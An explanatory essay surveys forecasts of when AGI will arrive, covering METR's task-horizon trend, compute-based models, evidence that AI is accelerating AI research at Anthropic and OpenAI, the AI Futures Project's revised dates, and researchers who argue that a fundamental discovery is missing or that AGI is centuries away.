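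The trend appeals to people who expect AGI soon because it has continued through several changes of method. GPT-2 only predicted text. Developers later added training on instructions, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the horizon kept doubling. A forecaster who extends the curve has to assume that researchers will keep finding improvements at about the usual rate, but doesn't have to know what the next one will be. If the horizon reaches a month, AI could carry out many whole projects that companies now give to an engineer or a researcher. To get from there to AGI, forecasters must also assume that skill at software tasks extends to the rest of intellectual work, which critics dispute.

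### Forecasts from computing power

Before METR's measurements, the best-known trend forecasts used computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft model known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She based her guesses on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood or, at the high end, the computation in all of evolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

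Cotra's forecast was much too cautious because it assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result only every two to three years. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated a halving time of about eight months. At that rate, a given amount of computation goes about 33,000 times further after ten years, compared with 16 times further if the halving time is two and a half years.

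### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

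The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Judging by the benchmark data alone, the acceleration could therefore be modest. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of what METR found most informative.

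Doubling the pace of progress requires more than doubling the pace of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from larger training runs and from better software. Call their contributions to the overall growth rate c and s. If c stays fixed while the total doubles, software progress must speed up by a factor k:

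c + k·s = 2(c + s), so k = 2 + c/s

The value of k is 3 if computing power and software contributed equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole speedup.

Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress grows with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays the same, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

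A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users. If agents instantly did 46% of a researcher's whole job and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.46)). A tenfold speedup would require AI to eliminate 90% of the researcher's working time.

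The comparison is rough because the companies differ and OpenAI's measure gives no credit when an agent does most of a task and a person finishes it. Researchers with AI assistants may also run experiments they would once have skipped. Still, Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused nearly all of the acceleration, and other causes could have contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that more computing power for experiments was one of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a method that people developed.

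The rise in OpenAI's figures supports the early forecasts better than their current level does. In seven months, the success rate went from 23% to 46%, which raised the odds of success from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing by the same factor every seven months, agents would complete 71% of these tasks by May 2027 and 87% by the end of that year. Two measurements can't establish a curve, and success on longer tasks would lag behind. But researchers who expect an SAR in 2027 or 2028 are expecting something like this growth to continue, not a sudden leap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also takes from METR's report that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

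Researchers had expected roughly this order of events before the latest acceleration. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a path on which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research, then runs whole research cycles. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good" at machine-learning research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

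The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about when automation would happen and what would follow. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample leans toward people who take self-improving AI seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found many of them through papers and workshops on the subject, and recruited ten through personal networks. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how such researchers reason than of how common their views are.

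Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Some cited the cost of computing, since a company may gain more by running the model on its own research than by selling access. If companies do keep these models internal, people who judge progress by released products will see the acceleration late.

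### How Kokotajlo's dates moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later through 2025 and earlier through 2026. News coverage often makes this history unclear because he has forecast several milestones. For most of 2026 his published median was for an Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
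| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About the end of 2025 | AC | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

The 2024 and 2025 dates come from *Introducing AI 2027*, a post that accompanied the project's best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025). In that work, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tell a detailed story in which AI automates its own research during 2027. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. Many readers took the story as a claim that AGI would arrive in 2027, so when the medians moved later, newspapers reported a retreat. The project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, to explain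 what its members had believed and when.

The late-2029 date came with a new forecasting model, which assumed smaller research speedups from AI before full automation. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, also found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% using data through July 2026.

In April 2026, new measurements brought the date forward by more than a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised task suite and the results of newer models, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, a judgment based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement. That change removes log₂ 3, or about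 1.6, doublings, which takes about six months off the forecast at his new pace.

By August the project had a method that did not require guessing the horizon an AC needs. It uses coding uplift u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

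The weak point is the estimate of present-day uplift. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. The METR figure is probably an underestimate, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

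The whole team then brought their dates forward because of METR's findings at Anthropic. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the findings implied AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then. A surprise that large justifies a large revision, but it also shows that the model was wrong about the process it was built to forecast, and the team has no firm explanation yet. The new dates come partly from the same model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, and partly from simpler extrapolations that range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. If METR's estimate is too high, most of these dates are too early.

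The project's members also disagree more than a single headline date suggests. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that AI able to fully automate coding (an AC) would arrive by April 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the early forecasts' main authors, had a median of January 2030 but left a 10% chance that even this milestone would come after October 2070.

### Whether the forecasts are marketing

Company leaders have a financial interest in short forecasts, since investors pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work. Cotra notes that Anthropic, in its US filing to sell stock to the public, told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

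Kokotajlo accepts that the leaders' statements might be marketing hype, but he says in the interview with 80,000 Hours that many researchers inside and outside the companies believe them too, including himself. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, at the risk of losing equity worth millions of dollars. He, Lifland and Christiano also conclude that developers should pause or slow down, which would hurt the companies' share prices.

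Anthropic's published figures don't fit the charge very well either, because if anything they played down how much AI had sped up the company's research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

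The outsiders are not necessarily neutral either. The AI Futures Project became famous for a story set in 2027, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of forecasting it. Their independence is a reason not to dismiss their forecasts as advertising, but the forecasts could still be wrong. Three of the project's staff did well in its forecasting contest on AI progress during 2025, placing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. However, the project reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen made their worst forecasts on RE-Bench, a test of AI's ability to do machine-learning research, where they predicted faster progress than occurred.

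## The view that a discovery is still missing

Other researchers doubt that present methods will produce AGI. They think these methods lack something basic that more computing power won't supply and that someone still has to discover. Several of the best-known researchers who hold this view expect AGI within about ten years, although people often cite the view as a reason to expect AGI late.

### What the AAAI survey asked

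The usual evidence that most researchers share this doubt is a survey in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report and surveyed the association's wider community. They received 475 responses, 67% of them from people who were mainly academics and about 20% from students.

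This result is compatible with almost any timeline. Someone who thinks AGI needs one new training method should answer "very unlikely" whether they expect a company to find it next year or expect to wait two centuries. Even Kokotajlo, who expects AI to automate research and then make the paradigm shifts itself, could agree with the majority.

The question also covered all current approaches, not only language models. Fortune (2025) nevertheless presented the result as support for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI.

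The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with bodies. If the share for the AGI questions was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered them. With 150 answers, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so sampling error doesn't put the majority in doubt. The larger uncertainty is whether people with strong opinions about AGI were more likely to answer.

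The answers are also old. AAAI published them in March 2025, about six months after the first models trained to reason at length came out, so "current approaches" would mean something different in late 2026.

The Decoder lists several gaps that the panel identified: long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning, and episodic memory, which is memory of particular events. Of the survey respondents who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% said human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques used to be symbolic. That would be a drastic change to systems that are almost entirely neural networks. But 79% of this group said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so it probably included many people who work on symbolic methods.

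### Three sizes of claim

"Something is missing" can mean that AGI needs an addition to LLMs, a new design within deep learning, or a replacement for deep learning. An addition, such as a better memory or another stage of training, leaves the language model in place. A new design keeps many-layered networks that learn by adjusting numerical weights, but changes what they learn from, what they predict or when they learn. A replacement would acquire and store knowledge in some other way.

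Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, mostly expect the missing discoveries to add to present models. Hassabis has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning and long-term planning, and he expects present models to be at least a key component of the final system. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy complained that AI agents could not learn continually or use a computer reliably, but he thought these problems were solvable, though difficult.

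The others want larger changes, though few of them want to abandon neural networks. When LeCun or Richard Sutton calls LLMs a dead end, he is rejecting a way of training and using networks, not deep learning itself.

### Learning that continues after release

Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson" and helped found reinforcement learning, thinks that an intelligent system must never stop learning. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after its developer releases it. If a user explains how her company handles refunds, the model can use the explanation while it remains in the context, the text currently available to the model. A saved note can put the explanation back in the context later, but the weights don't change. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton says it makes no sense to expect a PhD's expertise from a system that no longer learns.

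The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, explains why the simple version fails. In its most basic form, training changes each weight wᵢ after an example like this:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − α · gᵢ

Here gᵢ measures how the error on that example changes as the weight increases, and α, the step size, sets how far the weight moves. The same weights store many different skills and facts, so a step large enough to teach the refund policy from one conversation can damage unrelated knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, avoids the problem by combining data from many users into one update. That works for lessons that many users share, but it can't teach one customer's copy of the model how that customer works.

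Sutton's proposed solution has two parts. First, each weight gets its own step size, which the network also learns. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to change. Second, the network continually gains new units with random weights. Ordinary training starts with random weights but gradually loses their variety, after which the network struggles to learn anything new. Continual backprop, an algorithm that Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature*, adds such units.

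Javed says that developers would have to train a model from scratch with these methods, because it must learn how to learn along with everything else. He calls the approach a different paradigm, but on the scale used here it is a new design within deep learning, since the system is still a neural network that learns by reducing its errors.

In a September 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton also objected that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. An animal adjusts when the result of its action surprises it, he said, but an LLM makes no lasting adjustment when a user's reply is unexpected. Patel replied that models do adjust within a conversation, and that they often abandon a mistaken line of reasoning and start again. Both descriptions are accurate, but Sutton and Patel disagree about whether temporary adjustment is enough.

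### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the problem is generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models that passed very hard tests still made strange mistakes at work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

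Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks the models resemble an extreme version of the first. Companies choose many of their training problems with public tests in mind, so test scores rise faster than general ability.

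One objection is that people only seem to learn quickly because evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He finds it less plausible for mathematics and programming, which people also learn from few examples but which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He concludes that people may simply have a better way of learning than machines do.

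That is a good argument that a better method exists, but it gives little indication of how hard the method is to find. Sutskever says he has ideas about the underlying principle but won't discuss them in public, so nobody outside his company can judge them. He also concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the problem harder.

Sutskever is more specific about the value function, a running estimate of how well an attempt is going. In present training, he says, a model may take thousands of steps on a problem and learn nothing until a grader scores the final answer. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a value function would give a model that kind of early signal. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without it. A value function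 would be an addition to present training, while the principle behind generalization would probably require a new design. He still expects deep learning to provide it, and told Patel there is "nothing deep learning can't do".

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, made a similar argument in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and what it knew at the start. By this definition, a system that has mastered a thousand tasks through enormous practice may still not be very intelligent. His ARC puzzles test for intelligence in this sense. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help.

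Chollet wants to combine deep learning with program search. A neural network would suggest small programs to try, and the system would run each one on a puzzle's examples and keep those that reproduce the examples. It would store what it learned about the puzzle as an explicit program rather than a pattern spread over millions of weights. This approach falls between a new design and a replacement because it keeps the neural network, but only for part of the task.

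Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain to make future AI safe, expects the largest change on this list. He thinks AGI will come from an algorithm like the one the human cortex runs. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating text from people who had already worked things out. Humanity as a whole developed language, mathematics and industry with nobody to imitate, and Byrnes thinks an algorithm capable of that would work quite differently from an LLM. It would also need something like the brain's innate drives, which reward some outcomes and punish others.

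Sutskever's remarks about emotion suggest why such drives might matter. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions serve as a simple value function that evolution built in, though he allows that a model might pick up something equivalent from text.

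### Models of the world and explicit rules

LeCun, who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, thinks AI needs a world model: a learned program that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. With s for the present state and a for an action, the model computes

predicted next state = f(s, a)

A system can plan by considering several sequences of actions, applying f repeatedly to predict where each one leads, and choosing the sequence that ends closest to its goal. A robot clearing a table could predict that pushing a plate to the left will knock over a glass, and lift the plate instead. An LLM generates text one piece at a time, based on what it has learned to produce. It may discuss consequences along the way, but no separate part of the system predicts them and compares the options.

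In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that world models would have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data as well as text. He called the industry's bet that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he grants that LLMs can write code and pass the bar exam, but calls them "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data. He says this is why nobody has a domestic robot yet. His alternative is still a neural network that learns from data, so it too is a new design within deep learning.

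Patel argued the opposite to Sutton, saying LLMs contain the best world models anyone has built, because predicting text about the world requires some model of it. This seems right where text records consequences well. Fixing a program requires predicting what the changed program will do, and LeCun doesn't deny that LLMs can program. His objection is stronger for things people rarely write down, such as how far a wet glass slides when someone nudges it.

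The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks need to be supplemented with symbolic methods. A symbolic rule applies to any value of a variable, so someone who knows the procedure for addition can add numbers of any length. A network that has learned addition from examples, however, often fails on numbers much longer than those it trained on. Marcus wants systems that combine learning with explicit rules and records of facts.

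LLMs can now solve the addition problem with a symbolic tool, by writing a short program and running it. Marcus can fairly count this in his favor, but it also weakens the claim that a discovery is missing, because developers achieved it by giving an ordinary language model access to ordinary software. The remaining claim is that the symbolic part must be central to the system's reasoning, rather than a tool that a network can call.

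### How widely their dates differ

| | What is missing | Size of change | Estimate for AGI or something close to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis | Continual learning, long-term planning | Addition | 50% by 2030 (January 2026) |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, reliable computer use | Addition | About ten years (October 2025) |
| Sutskever | Generalization from few examples | New design | 5 to 20 years (November 2025) |
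| LeCun | Learned models of the physical world | New design | Years, perhaps a decade (October 2024) |
| Sutton | Continual learning from experience | New design | "Within reach", with no year (2026) |
| Chollet | Efficient adaptation to novelty | Between new design and replacement | About five years (August 2025) |
| Marcus | Explicit rules and facts | Between new design and replacement | No year, but a bet that AI will fail at least three of ten hard tasks through 2027 (December 2024) |
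| Byrnes | A brain-like learning algorithm | Replacement | Probably 5 to 25 years (June 2025) |

The size of the change a researcher thinks AGI requires is a poor guide to when they expect it. Chollet thinks a bigger change is needed than Karpathy does, but expects AGI in half the time. Byrnes's range ends in 2050, no later than the median LEAP expert's date. So knowing only that a researcher thinks LLMs are insufficient is little help in predicting when they expect AGI.

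The estimates also refer to different things. Sutskever was forecasting a system that learns as well as a person, which he compares to "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little at first and then becomes a programmer or a doctor. That system would count as AGI under the definition Gates used, but under LEAP's only once it had learned the jobs. That learning might not take long, since many copies could learn different jobs at once and pool what they learned.

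Sutton and Javed give a timeline for hardware but not for AGI. They hope to run a network with a trillion weights on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, within five to ten years. Sutton reasons that efficiency doubles every 18 months, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need about 20 in ten years. At that rate, it would still need about 200 watts after five years.

Most of the estimates in the table date from before the acceleration of 2026. Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed within months of his interview. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing most of his code himself in November to leaving most of it to agents in December. He was describing how useful the agents had become, and did not give a new date for AGI with the remark.

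### Whether additions will be enough

People who expect AGI soon have a strong reply, which is that critics have called limits fundamental before and then watched ordinary additions remove them. LeCun used to argue that LLMs must fail at long tasks because their errors compound. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and one error ruins the result, the chance of getting through n steps is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

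A model that makes one error per thousand steps and can't recover from errors would complete 1,000 steps 37% of the time and 10,000 steps almost never. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems trained models to notice mistakes and go back, without requiring a new kind of network. If a model repairs 99% of its errors, its chance of completing 10,000 steps rises to about 90%.

Years of scaling had barely improved language models' scores on Chollet's original ARC puzzles, and GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 76%. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance in adapting to novelty, but he didn't consider o3 AGI, and he has since helped produce harder tests.

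The year's results in mathematics extend the reply to original research. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This shows that LLMs can do more than rearrange what people already knew. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

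The proof is weaker evidence against Sutton, because he had already treated mathematics as a separate case more than a year earlier. When Patel pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics involves working out the consequences of known rules, while in the physical world an agent first has to learn what the consequences are. He makes the same distinction in the Sequoia Capital interview and adds that the field has essentially no examples of systems that learn a model and then plan with it. That claim is too strong, because Google DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the results of its moves in Go, chess and Atari games without access to the rules, and planned with those predictions. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with high-level concepts it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

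Sutskever answers that each success of this kind required its own training. Companies build training problems for a skill and the skill improves, but the model's ability to learn something unfamiliar barely changes. He expects present methods to "go some distance and then peter out". Because he gave no date for this and expects improvement in the meantime, the rapid progress of the past year doesn't contradict him, but his view is also difficult to test. Measuring how well models learn unfamiliar tasks would test it better than another high score in mathematics.

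Javed asks who would produce the training data if the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic all went on vacation. He means that the present approach depends on human experts to choose what models train on, while a system that learned from its own experience would not. The argument was stronger when people did nearly all of that work. If AI takes over the design of training problems, as those who expect AGI soon predict, the present approach will no longer depend on human experts for it.

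Patel took a middle position after his interview with Sutton. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still useful for getting started. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton describes. In that case, Sutton would be right that his design is best but wrong that AGI requires it.

The critics have money at stake, as do the companies they criticize. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and Sutskever's has raised $7 billion, both by promising something better than today's LLMs. Some of the interviews also come from interested parties. In Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, LeCun says "absolutely no" to the idea that today's models will reach human-level intelligence, and the interviewer's firm is an investor in AMI Labs.

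In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Sutskever's company might soon launch a model that updates its weights as it reads. The evidence was weak, consisting of an investor's remark about the launch date and a post by a researcher who claimed to have tried a model from a company he didn't name. But if SSI or anyone else gets such a model to work without catastrophic forgetting, many of the people in the table would have reason to move their dates earlier, since several of them have been waiting for a model that keeps learning.

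## The view that general AI is centuries away or will never come

Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet doubt that present methods are enough, but still expect something close to AGI within about twenty years. Other researchers share their doubt and conclude that AGI is centuries away or will never come. The best record of this view is a set of interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the interviewees have probably changed their minds since then, but people still give most of the same reasons.

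### The 2022 interviews

Gates drew 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. The invitation offered payment and mentioned the benefits and risks of AI in general, but not AI safety or the risks from advanced AI. Gates later recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those invited responded, which favored sociable people with time to spare. The sample was also fairly junior, with 38 PhD students among the 97 and a typical age of about 30.

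Gates introduced the question about AGI by saying that deep learning had taken off in 2012 and that, ten years later, GPT-3 could write text, translate, and do some programming and mathematics. If money, talent, algorithms and hardware kept improving, Gates said, the field might scale up to very general systems, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, or it might "hit some sort of ceiling and need a paradigm shift" (*Interview with cvgig*). Gates then asked whether such systems would ever exist, by any route, and if so when. Interviewees who answered that AGI would need a paradigm shift were choosing an option Gates had just described, so their answers are weaker evidence than if they had raised the idea themselves.

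At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said such systems would come, and 72 of those gave some idea of when.

| Answer given at any point | People | Share of the 72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 50 years | 23 | 32% |
| In 50 to 200 years | 29 | 40% |
| In more than 200 years | 13 | 18% |
| A very wide range | 20 | 28% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some people gave several answers. Someone who first said forty years and later in the interview said three hundred counts in two rows.

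Thirty interviewees said at some point that AGI would never happen, and 21 of them, or 22% of all interviewees, gave no date at any other point. Of the nine who also gave a date, four said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200, and two said less than 50. Gates's team checked four of these nine transcripts and found that the interviewees gave the date after they had said "never", so they may have changed their minds as they talked. Overall, 31% of interviewees gave no answer other than "never" or "more than 200 years".

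Answers differed by field. Nobody who worked on natural language processing, the field that led to ChatGPT, expected AGI within 50 years. Of the 25 people who listed deep learning as a specialty and answered the question, 28% did. People in computer vision were somewhat more likely than others to say AGI would never come. People who gave earlier dates tended to have more heavily cited work.

Many of these groups are too small to support firm conclusions. The team classified people in two ways, by their descriptions of their own work and by their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the results often differed. The labels for the answers are also rough. One assistant assigned most of them without blinding, and Gates corrected some but did not check them all. The overall finding that the field is divided would hold despite many errors, but a difference of a few people between two fields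 might not.

### How a thousand-year answer comes about

The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* put general AI "50 plus years" away. Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, and the neuroscientist didn't know but hoped it would be sooner. If the neuroscientist had politely agreed to a thousand years, the transcript would now contain that figure as an expert forecast, even though Gates had suggested it.

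Answers like "maybe in 1000 years" are common, and they probably mean much the same as this neuroscientist's "I don't know". The speaker sees no route to AGI and picks a large number to express that. A literal forecast of a thousand years would be a much stronger claim, because the forecaster would need a reason to think that the next nine centuries of research will fail.

Some people give no number. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that machines as smart as people would probably exist one day but were "very far off". He later took part in Gates's project, and *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* lists him as one of two people who let Gates publish their interviews under their names.

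### No visible path from current progress

Those who said AGI would never come most often explained that they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Many people told Gates they would have to see more progress before they could consider the possibility. Taken at face value, this view rests on the evidence available in early 2022, so someone who holds it should change their mind when the evidence changes.

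The neuroscientist gave the most precise version of this reason, which is that any curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first. Suppose that progress would follow an exponential curve x if nothing limited it, but that a ceiling L exists. A standard S-shaped curve is then

y = x / (1 + x/L)

Logistic growth stays within 10% of a pure exponential until it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and a gap that small is hard to detect in noisy measurements. Early progress therefore can't show whether a ceiling exists or how high it is. This is a good reason not to extrapolate exponential progress forever, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling lies below human ability. It supports uncertainty about whether general AI will arrive more than it supports the claim that it never will.

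The neuroscientist thought that deep learning might get stuck within about ten years. That could still happen by 2032, but progress has continued since the interview. Weeks afterward, DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gates noted that the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general" AI moved earlier when Gato and several large language models came out that spring, and he considered these models new evidence that scaling works. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has since kept doubling, and faster than before. By October 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also expected human-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier than those surveyed in 2022 had.

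The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. It argues that current systems learn very slowly and inefficiently, that more scale won't fix this, and that every account of how they could become AGI by then either relies on something impossible or contradicts itself. The forecast covers only a few years, so someone who accepts it could still expect AGI in 2045.

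The figure of 1 in 1,000 also seems too low. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is mistaken, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, the overall chance is at least 1%, ten times the stated limit. The lack of a convincing account is weak evidence, because few people in early 2022 could have described the route to the systems of 2026.

### The brain, the body and creativity

Some interviewees thought that AGI would have to wait until science fully understood the brain. Gates answered people who thought human intelligence was impossible to build by arguing that evolution made humans, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. His argument also applies here, because evolution made humans without understanding the brain.

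Later results also count against this reason. Nobody knows how the brain does mathematics, yet Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The reason is stronger for abilities where people still clearly lead, such as learning from few examples. But even there, copying the brain's learning algorithm might be enough, and finding it would take much less than a complete understanding of the brain. Steven Byrnes believes AGI needs such an algorithm, and he expects AGI in 5 to 25 years.

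The neuroscientist Gates interviewed made the milder claim that researchers need to understand the networks they train, because otherwise they can't tell what went wrong when progress stalls. This may be true of a single method, but fields often start progressing again by switching to another. Go programs became stronger than people after developers combined search with deep learning, and nobody first had to work out in detail why the older programs had stalled.

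Other interviewees thought that intelligence requires a body, perhaps even a robot that grows up among people as a child does. Some jobs need hands, so AI can't do "every task" without good robots, but a definition of AGI limited to desk work avoids this problem. The more interesting claim is that a mind can't learn to reason well without acting in the physical world. Language models now write large programs and prove theorems after training mostly on text, which is strong evidence against this claim for abstract work. These results are much weaker evidence about physical common sense, where LeCun's objections still apply. If bodies do turn out to be necessary, AGI will have to wait for better robots, but there is no reason to think this must take centuries. Among Gates's interviewees, nobody in robotics, neuroscience or cognitive science, the fields that know most about bodies and brains,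 simply said that AGI would never happen.

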